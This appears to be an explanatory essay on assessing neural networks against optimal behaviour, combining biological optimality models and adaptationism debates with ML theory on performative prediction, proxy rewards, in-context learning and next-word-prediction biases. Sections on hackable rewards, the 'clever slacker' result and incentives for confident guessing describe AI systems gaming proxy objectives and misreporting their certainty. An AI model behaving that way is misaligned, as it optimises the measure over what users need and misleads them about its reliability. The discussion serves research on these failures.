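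Which of the four environments matters depends on the claim. An assessor explaining why a network has a feature should look at the text and graders that shaped the network, but an assessor judging whether a hospital should buy the network should look at the hospital where it would be used.

### When outputs change the environment

A deployed model can change the situations it later encounters. Richard Lewontin made a similar point about organisms in the 1980s, when he objected to the idea that organisms evolve to solve ready-made problems in their environments. Beavers, for example, live in ponds created by their own dams, so it seems impossible to specify a beaver's environment without describing what beavers do.

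Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the machine-learning version its name, performative prediction, in 2020. A prediction is performative if making it changes what happens, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to another road. Consider a music service that predicts, with probability q, that a listener will choose jazz over pop. The service also uses q to decide what to feature on her screen, and that affects her choice. Suppose the true chance that she picks jazz is

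0.2 + 0.6q

The service retrains regularly on the listener's latest choices. If it starts at q = 0.8, she picks jazz 68 per cent of the time. Retraining moves q to 0.68, after which she picks jazz about 61 per cent of the time, and q keeps falling towards 0.5, where prediction and behaviour agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. With the logarithmic loss used for next-word prediction, the average loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, but it would have been 0.67 if the service had stayed at q = 0.8. The forecast would have been 12 percentage points too high, but the loss would have been lower because pushing jazz would have made the listener easier to predict.

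An assessor can avoid this problem by describing the environment as a rule for how it would respond to every possible output. The formula for the listener is such a rule. It holds whatever the service does, so the assessor can write it down without knowing the service's outputs, just as a biologist can say how a stream would respond to a dam of any height. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, this rule is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. The assessor must also state whether steering people counts as success. If the service is supposed to find music that the listener would have chosen unprompted, the lower loss at q = 0.8 does not count in its favor.

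A calculation of the best behaviour can be invalid if it leaves out how the environment responds to the agents. Brennan and colleagues assume that the agents' behaviour does not affect each action's chance of being the rewarded one, so their result may not hold if the agents become so common that customers change their expectations.

### How the objective and the demand come apart

Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a popular falsehood, and the other 20 per cent give the truth. One predictor matches these frequencies. Another puts 99 per cent on the truth. Their average losses, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are:

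- matching the texts: −0.8·ln 0.8 − 0.2·ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50
- 99 per cent on the truth: −0.8·ln 0.01 − 0.2·ln 0.99 ≈ 3.69

The second predictor does far worse on the training objective, and gradient descent would move it away from the truth. Nearly all of its loss comes from the false texts, to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred. If the environmental demand is to answer correctly, the second predictor is better, because a model that answers according to the first predictor's probabilities is right only one time in five.

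A model trained on next-word prediction can still learn the truth. If the falsehood comes from forum posts and the truth from encyclopedias, a predictor that can tell the two sources apart may have a loss close to zero, and it will give the truth when the surrounding text looks like an encyclopedia. But the objective does not favour giving the truth in every context. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy errors from their training text, and that later stages of training reduce some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

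Later training can introduce a different conflict. Suppose a model has an answer in mind and a 30 per cent chance of being right. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an error costs 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues give the general rule. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with confidence p should answer when

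p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) > 0

which holds exactly when p is greater than t. An error that costs 1 point makes it worth answering above 50 per cent confidence, and one that costs 9 points makes it worth answering only above 90 per cent. They propose that benchmarks print the threshold in the instructions, so that a single model can do well at every setting.

Kalai and colleagues use this analysis of scoring rules to explain why confident errors survive the later stages of training. Their explanation depends on developers tuning models to do well on benchmarks, but the analysis does not show how strongly they do this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones and the reward model learns that preference. Some evidence also comes from GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions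 matched its accuracy closely after next-word prediction training but less closely after reinforcement learning.

The problem persists in recent measurements. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 per cent compared with 40 per cent), but given one right and one wrong answer, someone going by hedging alone would identify the wrong one only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rewards for guessing would produce this pattern, but so would a model's inability to detect its own uncertainty, and these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

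### Rewards that leave something out

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to train on one reward, the proxy, while caring about another, the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1 point. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy gives points for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, so leaving out the kitchen looks harmless. The proxy can also ignore small differences in value without making the pair hackable. Giving 1 point for each room works if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points,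 but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

The proxy in the apparently harmless case can be hacked once the robot may act at random. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 point a day. A robot that cleans all three rooms on 60 per cent of days and nothing on the rest averages 1.2 points a day, but it cleans only 1.8 rooms a day on average, compared with the first robot's 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if random behaviour is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all behaviours identically or one of them scores all behaviours equally. Considering only behaviours that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

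A single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if the reversal is slight and training is unlikely to find it, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards do not guarantee hacking. In an experimental study they cite, Alexander Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand, and training on them led to hacking in five of nine settings.

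Xu proves a complementary result about rewards that omit part of what the user asked for. Suppose the user wants a correct answer in a table, but the training reward checks only whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns the same reward in a table or in loose prose, so a model that always answers correctly in prose is optimal for the training reward but suboptimal for the complete one. The proof requires that the model reach a situation where another action would earn the same training reward and do better on the omitted part. Xu calls the result a "clever slacker" and applies the same analysis to models that find the right answer by a shortcut and then write out reasoning that played no part in finding it.

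In such a case the objective favours neither behaviour, so the problem is easy to fix. Any bonus for tables, however small, breaks the tie, and Xu shows that behaviour can then change abruptly. The popular falsehood is harder to fix because the objective rewards the wrong answer, and that reward would outweigh a small bonus for the truth. An objective that ignores a goal can also work against it when goals compete for limited resources. If a robot has only an hour for the whole house, time spent on an unrewarded kitchen is taken from the rewarded rooms, whereas with all day it could do both. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that if a proxy ignores some of the things people care about, optimising it can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Their result assumes that each further unit of a good adds less value and requires giving up more of the others.

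### Splitting the shortfall into three gaps

When a system falls short of what its environment demands, the fault may lie in the network's architecture, in the training objective or in the training itself. Four scores, all measured by the demand, separate these:

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible behaviour (B) | 100 |
| Best this network could do with any parameter values (N) | 92 |
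| Best for the training objective (O) | 70 |
| What the trained model does (M) | 74 |

The shortfall of 26 is then a sum:

B − M = (B − N) + (N − O) + (O − M) = 8 + 22 − 4

The architecture gap (8) is the shortfall due to what the network cannot do. The objective gap (22) is the shortfall from optimising the training objective instead of the demand. The training gap (−4) is the difference between the objective's optimum and where training ended.

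Scores like these could come from a pharmacy's telephone assistant. Out of 100 typical questions, the staff handbook answers 78, and the other 22 depend on medical records the assistant cannot see. The pharmacy wants the 78 answered correctly and the 22 passed to a pharmacist, and it counts a guess as a failure even if it happens to be right. Eight of the handbook questions need longer calculations than the network can carry out, so its best possible score is 92. During training, the grader gives a point for any answer that matches the doctor's and nothing for passing a question on. The best behaviour for that objective is to guess on all 22, which scores 70 by the pharmacy's standard. The trained model misses two handbook questions it could have got right but passes six of the 22 to the pharmacist, so it scores 68 + 6 = 74. Because its training was incomplete, it scores two points lower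 on the handbook questions and six points higher on the rest than it would with the best behaviour for the training objective.

The architecture gap cannot be negative, because no network can beat the best possible behaviour. The objective gap cannot be negative either, because N is the highest score that any parameter values would give. The training gap can be negative, because a model that stops short of the objective's optimum may score higher by the demand than the optimum does. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A model saved just before the collapse has a negative training gap. Researchers have also measured a negative training gap in models that learn regression from examples in their prompts. The model still cannot score above N, so a negative training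 gap can at most cancel the objective gap. Unfinished training therefore never helps when the objective and the demand coincide, because the objective gap is then zero.

Each gap depends on choices that the assessor should state. If several behaviours tie for the best score on the objective, as with the table and the prose in Xu's case, O could be any of their scores on the standard of success. Taking the lowest is reasonable because it shows how badly a system can do while still being perfect by the objective. It can also be unclear what the objective includes. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model strays from its earlier behaviour. The effect of this penalty falls in the training gap if the assessor counts only the reward as the objective, and in the objective gap if the assessor also counts the penalty.

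It can sometimes be proved that a model's architecture limits how well it performs, however long it trains. Until the 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider such a model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model has to make the same prediction for both, and it gets at least half of the answers wrong.

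Most cases take more investigation. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in 2024, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base model to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts one D. If the assistant has room to write things out, V3's error therefore comes from its training. If it must answer at once, the error could still come from the architecture, because the model receives text in chunks of several letters.

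An assessor can often narrow down N by training a copy of the network directly on the demand. For the pharmacy, the assessor would reward the copy for passing on the 22 questions as well as for answering the 78. The architecture allows any score the copy reaches, so if the copy reaches 90, the architecture gap is at most 10. For O, the assessor can continue the original training until the objective stops improving, although gradient descent may have settled in a local minimum that is not the lowest.

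## Working out the best behaviour and comparing the model with it

Training a copy of a network directly on the demand shows what that copy can do, but another copy might do better. In a simple enough environment, an assessor can instead calculate the best behaviour and check how close the model comes to it. Biologists developed this method for animals, and psychologists and computer scientists later adapted it to minds and machines.

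### How biologists calculate an optimum

An optimality model calculates the best available behaviour, given a set of options, a measure of success and stated constraints. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith explained the approach in a 1990 review, *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology*. Parker's work on yellow dung flies is a standard example. Males wait for females at fresh cowpats. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the one before and delays his search for the next female.

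The options here are mating times, t, and the measure of success is eggs fertilised per minute. One constraint is the time it takes to find and guard a female, about 156 minutes. The other is a curve, g(t), which gives the share of her eggs that a male fertilises by mating for t minutes. The best mating time is the one that maximises

g(t) / (156 + t)

Parker measured the curve in experiments and calculated a best time of about 41 minutes. Real males averaged about 36 minutes. The model also predicts that if females become harder to find, the 156 minutes will increase and males should stay longer with each one.

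Parker and Maynard Smith thought that optimality models test whether biologists have understood the constraints and the measure of success, and that a close match does not prove animals optimal. A biologist who finds a five-minute discrepancy therefore looks for something the model left out. That is reasonable for someone who already accepts that selection shaped the trait. But an assessor who is still asking whether a system is well designed cannot explain away every shortfall like this, because then no system could fail the assessment.

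### Rational analysis of minds and networks

The psychologist John Anderson turned the method into a procedure for studying human thought, which he called rational analysis. His 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* gives six steps:

1. State the system's goal.
2. Describe the environment in which it pursues that goal.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Calculate the best behaviour under these assumptions.
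5. Compare this with how the system behaves.
6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the procedure to memory in 1991. They found that the longer a word had been absent from New York Times headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day. Human memories fade along a similar curve, so forgetting may be a sensible way to keep the most useful memories easy to recall.

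The first step is easier with a language model than with a person, because people wrote the training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the calculated optimum is useful even if a model only roughly approximates it, because the model's departures from it are what need a mechanistic explanation.

Some tests of rationality leave out the environment. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models fill in psychological questionnaires designed for people, including one about how much they enjoy thinking. A high score on such a questionnaire doesn't show that a model does well at anything in particular. The benchmark's games are closer to an optimality model because they have payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the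 other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The benchmark counts betrayal as rational when the game is played once. When the game repeats without end, the benchmark gives cooperation a high score, because a player who betrays the other can lose the other's future help.

Another approach is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements systematically broke rules of this kind. A forecaster that fails this check cannot be optimal, but its forecasts can pass and still be useless. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara tomorrow a probability of 90 per cent and no rain 10 per cent would pass.

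### The best program for a given machine

Calculating the best conceivable act is often too demanding, because working out that act takes time and memory that the system may not have. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, in 1995. It applies to programs instead of single acts:

l* = the program l, out of all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

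V is the machine's average score when it runs the program in environment E. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would score higher in E.

A simplified version of Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example, with invented numbers, shows how the standard works. A machine sorts letters on a moving belt. Half the letters leave the belt after two seconds and half after four, and the machine cannot detect in advance which are which. It has a quick check that takes one second and reads 80 per cent of addresses correctly, and a careful check that takes three seconds and reads 95 per cent correctly.

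| Program | Short-stay letters | Long-stay letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful check only | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Quick check, then careful check if time remains | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

The third program is the best of these, even though it sends one letter in eight to the wrong place. Putting each of those letters in the right bin would have been a better act, but no program built from these two checks would have done so every time. With a processor twice as fast, both checks would fit into two seconds and the same program would average 95 per cent.

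For a neural network, the machine is the architecture plus any limit on how much the network may write before it answers, and the program is the parameter values. The bounded optimum is therefore the best score this network could get with any parameters, which is N in the sum of three gaps. Whether gradient descent would find those parameters is a separate question, and it is important in the best-studied case.

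### Two optima for one regression problem

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough for them to calculate the best behaviour exactly.

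Each prompt is a series of inputs x with their answers y, and the network has to predict the answer to the next input. The answers follow the rule

y = w·x + noise

Here x is a list of eight numbers, w is a list of eight weights, and w·x is the sum of each number times its weight. The weights stay the same within a prompt but are never given to the network, so it has to infer them from the examples. Each list of weights is one task. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks, w₁ to wₙ, at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and trained the network only on prompts from that set.

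If the network will only ever face the tasks in the set, its best estimate of the weights is an average over them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum inside the exponential measures how badly task i fits the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit badly get almost no weight. This estimate gives the lowest possible training loss.

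If the network may face any task from the bell curve, including new ones, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one input per row, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, where the bell curve is centred, and has less effect as the number of examples grows. When each input is a single number, the formula becomes Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

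Suppose each task has only one weight, the training set has two tasks, with weights −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments.

| True weight | Examples in the prompt | Average over training tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a training task) | One: x = 1, y = 1.7 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 (a new task) | One: x = 1, y = 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 (a new task) | Ten with x = 1, averaging y = 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.78 |

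On the training task, the first method identifies the weight from a single noisy example, while ridge regression's estimate is still far off. On the new task, the first method converges on 2 because that is the closest weight available to it, and more examples only increase its confidence. The two optimal methods therefore give clearly different answers, so an assessor can tell which one a trained network resembles.

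With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the average over training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts from the same tasks made the networks more specialised in those tasks, whereas above it, the same extra training made them more like ridge regression, and they solved new tasks about as well as possible.

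The networks above the threshold did not minimise their training objective. The average over training tasks would have given them a lower training loss. But they are close to perfect if judged on solving any task from the bell curve. This is a case of the negative training gap described earlier.

Raventós and colleagues tested two mundane explanations. The network might have blurred thousands of memorised tasks together, so they built a blurred version of the first method and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still beat it. The network might also have needed more training, so they trained a smaller network for four times as long, but its threshold stayed where it was. However, a penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold, and making the small network deeper raised it.

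### Why a network might prefer the wrong optimum

The result is puzzling if lowering the loss is all that matters in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The average over training tasks has a lower loss, but a network has to store every task to compute it. Ridge regression needs only one short procedure, however many tasks there are.

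They studied the regression problem and two others. In one, the network is given a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next. A memorising predictor stores the urns used in training and works out which of them the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities, so after three red balls and one blue it gives red a probability of 4/6. In the third problem, the network labels a distorted item, either by recalling the item from training or by copying the label of a similar item in the prompt.

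Their account treats the network's prediction as a mixture:

prediction = p × (memorising predictor) + (1 − p) × (generalising predictor)

The share p depends on how long training has gone on and how many tasks it included:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ·T^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

- T is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks.
- ΔK is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software and taking the smallest file size, which they then raised to a power, β.
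- α and γ set how quickly the network learns from its data.

Early in training, T is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. As T grows, the loss term catches up and the network may switch to memorising. Earlier researchers had seen this happen and called it transient generalisation. With more training tasks there is more to store, so ΔK goes up, and the two predictors give more similar answers, so ΔL goes down. Both changes delay the switch, which comes when the two terms are equal:

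T* = (ΔK / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α is one half, for example, the exponent is 2. A change that doubles ΔK and halves ΔL then makes the bracket four times as large, so the switch takes sixteen times as long to arrive. This can put the switch beyond any practical length of training, and the network would look to an experimenter as if it had settled on generalising for good.

The equation fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated α, β and γ separately for each of 72 combinations of problem and network design, using 11 training runs per combination. In regression, the equation accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions, and it also predicted well for numbers of tasks and training steps left out of the fitting. An alternative that estimates a separate mixture for every number of tasks and every point in training would need over 900 parameters for many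 of these combinations, and couldn't predict conditions it hadn't been fitted to.

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that a network with enough tasks keeps getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in runs with 256 or 512 tasks the network was approaching both predictors, but the memorising one faster. They expect it to switch to memorising eventually, although it had not done so after 100,000 steps. If they are right, a favourable judgement of such a network holds only for a certain amount of training.

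These are small networks on artificial problems where only two strategies matter, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their equation only to behaviour on tasks seen in training. Nobody can write down the best behaviour for a general-purpose assistant in the same way. But the case shows that a network's behaviour can differ greatly from the optimum of its training objective, even when an assessor can calculate that optimum exactly.

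### Predicting errors from the training objective

Language models are too complicated for an exact calculation, but an assessor can predict which questions should be hard for a good next-word predictor. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-word prediction). One task was decoding messages in the rot-13 cipher.

Only one sentence fits a given message in rot-13, so a perfect predictor would decode likely and unlikely sentences equally well. The prediction that a real model will not do so depends on adding a limit. By Bayes' rule,

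P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext, and the second is how common the answer is in general. If the model's estimate of the fit is imperfect, several candidates remain plausible, and how common each one is helps to decide between them.

Suppose a model is unsure whether a scrambled word is "form" or "from". The letters favour "form" by three to one, but "from" is twenty times as common in ordinary text. The odds are 20 to 3 for "from", so "from" is right in 87 per cent of such cases. A model that answers "from" is making the best use of poor evidence, as long as its inputs resemble ordinary text. On a test with equal numbers of both words, it would be wrong about "form" every time.

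To vary how likely the answers were, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with grammatical but improbable ones, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an original sentence and 13 per cent when it was a shuffled one. Its mistakes often produced more familiar text, such as "Annabeth" for the name "Annathon".

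The same pattern appeared in other tasks that have a single right answer. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent when there were 29, a number that people write less often.

Performance also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 was much better at rot-13 than at rot-2, which moves each letter two places. The two are equally simple, but rot-13 appears about 60 times as often on the internet. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. Better prompts can improve the scores, and the comparison remains valid as long as both conditions get the same prompt.

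### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on an early version of o1. It did much better overall than previous models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

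With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared at first, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it produced much more hidden reasoning before answering when it had to use the second letters, which is the rarer task.

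McCoy and colleagues see these results as consistent with their approach, since o1 was trained to reason but probably also trained heavily on next-word prediction. But o1 is a weaker test of the approach than GPT-4 was, because if the effect of probability had vanished, the reasoning training would have explained that equally well. OpenAI had not published the training details, so nobody could calculate in advance how much of the effect should remain.

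Later work has also used ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a method that uses examples of a task to write instructions for a model. The instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs off the end of the alphabet. The models tested on ciphers included GPT-4o and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are not evidence about the strongest models of 2026. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), researchers designed a cipher task in which the message gives no meaningful evidence for any particular shift. A model that still favours one shift must be relying on its prior expectation, the prior in Bayes' rule. Ordinary decoding mixes this expectation with the evidence, so measuring it separately leaves less room to guess at it afterwards.

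### When any behaviour looks optimal

Anderson's sixth step, revising the assumptions until they fit, is also where the method is most open to abuse. As shown earlier, any behaviour is optimal for some payoff, and it is also optimal under some set of constraints. If an assessor assumes that the system could only have done what it did, then it did the best it could. An assessor can also change the assumed environment. A forecaster that gives condition A a probability of one half in the 70/30 environment is making the best possible forecast for a 50/50 environment, so an assessor could say that it is "adapted" to the 50/50 one.

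The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this objection to Bayesian models of human thought in 2012, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, a comparison that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had used against biologists. Bowers and Davis argued that researchers choose the prior expectations, the noise and the payoffs after seeing the data, so a good fit is unsurprising. They also complained that researchers seldom check whether a simpler model that isn't claimed to be optimal would fit as well.

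Research on vision shows how the problem can arise. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained that low-contrast objects seem to move more slowly than they do because the evidence about their speed is poor, so the brain relies on a prior expectation that most things move slowly. But in 2006, Peter Thompson and colleagues reported that low contrast can make fast-moving objects seem faster. A modeller can accommodate this result by changing the prior or the noise assumed at high speeds, so that the viewer still counts as optimal.

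Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in the same year. They argued that Bayesian inference, like neural networks, is a framework for building models, so data can refute the individual models but not the framework. They also denied that most people who use the framework are trying to show that humans are optimal. This is a fair defence of the framework as a research tool, and it matches how Parker and Maynard Smith described optimality models in biology. It is less helpful to an assessor who wants to show that a system is well designed, because the assessor needs some result that would count against that claim.

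A better defence is to compare the same system in two conditions. *Embers of Autoregression* mentions that Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. With language models the comparison is even better controlled, because GPT-4 has the same parameters whether the answer is likely or unlikely. Any fixed limit on the model applies to both conditions, so adjusting it cannot easily produce a difference in either direction.

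We still need to consider a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4 may decode likely sentences better just because it has had more practice with the words in them. McCoy and colleagues expected practice to affect both encoding and decoding, but expected a bias towards probable answers to matter mainly in decoding, where the likely sentence is the output. When GPT-4 encoded sentences into rot-13, its accuracy was 21 per cent for likely sentences and 11 per cent for unlikely ones. The difference was larger in decoding, where it scored 51 and 13 per cent. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in encoding. These results favour a bias towards probable answers as the explanation, although GPT-4's low encoding scores left less room for a difference to appear.

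The objection applies more strongly to Wurgaft and colleagues' account, because it depends on numbers fitted to the networks' behaviour. In three of the classification conditions, their complexity measure did not predict how strongly the networks preferred to memorise when there were few tasks. They multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those conditions, after which the fit was good but not perfect. They report this and call it a heuristic, but it is the kind of adjustment that Bowers and Davis had in mind, and it means that the fit in those three conditions is not independent evidence for the theory.

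Without the exponent β, the estimated preference for simple solutions was much too strong, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks needed a smaller β. They suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. That may be true, but so far β has been estimated from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also note that Liam Carroll and colleagues derived a similar equation from different assumptions, using a different measure of complexity. The data therefore support some trade-off between loss and complexity more strongly than they support this particular version.

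Even if every number came from an independent source, the choice of constraints would remain a difficulty. Networks tend to learn simple solutions, and an assessor who counts this tendency as a constraint will conclude that the network did the best it could given how it learns. Counting it can make predictions accurate, but doing the best it could in this sense is not much of an achievement. Russell and Subramanian's standard avoids this problem by holding only the machine fixed and comparing every program it could run, including those that training would never find. An assessor can still use the network's learning tendencies to explain its behaviour, while leaving them out when judging how good that behaviour is.

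### Predictions to fix in advance

Before looking at the results, an assessor should write down:

1. **The options.** These are the behaviours the system could have produced, with evidence from somewhere other than the test itself, such as a copy of the network trained to do something different.
2. **The payoff and the frequencies.** For next-word prediction, the payoff is the loss, and the frequencies come from counts of the training text.
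3. **The limits, as numbers.** Memory and the permitted length of an answer are easy to state. A fitted quantity such as β needs a value from one set of conditions before the assessor uses it in another.
4. **A result that would count against the model.** In the cipher experiment, equal accuracy on likely and unlikely answers would have done so, as long as GPT-4 was still making mistakes on both.
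5. **What a simpler rival predicts.** If it predicts the same result, the test cannot separate the two.

Wurgaft and colleagues report that β falls exponentially as the network gets wider. To test this, someone could extend the curve to an untested width, estimate α and γ from early in a training run, and publish the step at which the network should switch from generalising to memorising. If the switch came at a very different step, the curve would describe only the networks already tested.

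## Using the training history to tell adaptations from by-products

Even if a network's behaviour matches a calculated optimum, some of the features behind it may be there for other reasons. The biologist George C. Williams made this point about organisms using the example of a fox that keeps running along its own tracks in the snow. Dawkins retells it in *Foxes in the Show*. The fox's paws flatten the snow, so each trip is easier and faster than the last. In a hard winter, the saved energy might keep the fox alive. But foxes have paws for running, and the paws would flatten snow whether or not that helped.

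A feature can also be an adaptation and have no present use. Sterelny and Griffiths count the human appendix as an adaptation because it once housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, although it no longer raises anyone's fitness. So knowing what a feature does now is not enough to tell why it is there. Biologists usually have to reconstruct a feature's history from what survives, but developers of neural networks can save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and can repeat the training with one thing changed.

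### The spandrels of San Marco

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), the best-known attack on careless claims of adaptation, begins in St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The cathedral's dome rests on four rounded arches, and any dome built this way leaves four tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, between the arches. The artists made good use of them, filling each with a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. The figures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the builders made the spaces for them.

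Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake. They accused their colleagues of splitting organisms into separate traits, thinking up a purpose for each, and looking for another purpose whenever the first one failed. For example, a museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it stand up. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that it used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of evolving a bigger head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by measuring how the sizes of body parts vary together.

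Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the males of two nests were away, Barash put a stuffed male near each nest, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their mates. They attacked much less after the eggs were laid. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most when a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another group repeated the study on a related species and found no aggression by males towards their mates. They suggested that replacement mates must be scarcer in that species, so that both results still fitted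 evolutionary theory.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, can fall into the same habit. Suppose someone finds a neuron that is active for French text and concludes that the network uses it to write French. If the network writes French just as well without the neuron, they can say that other neurons provide a backup, which may be true but needs its own test.

Maynard Smith had answered such criticism in 1978 by arguing that optimality models test hypotheses about particular constraints, not whether nature optimises. He later made the same argument with Parker. But if biologists respond to every failed model with another optimality model, they never test the assumption that selection shaped the trait.

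Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, shows that much of the dispute comes from running together three claims:

- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful, and faces so few constraints, that biologists can largely predict the results of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it.
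- Methodological adaptationism is the advice to start by looking for good design.

None of the three implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim without the empirical one, since Dawkins is willing to attribute most genetic change at the molecular level to chance. Williams may have thought selection very powerful, yet he told biologists to invoke adaptation only when they had to. Maynard Smith's reply mainly supports the methodological advice, because a departure from the optimum can reveal a constraint that would otherwise go unnoticed. Someone assessing a neural network can follow the same advice by using the training objective as a first guess about why a feature exists, without assuming that it explains every feature.

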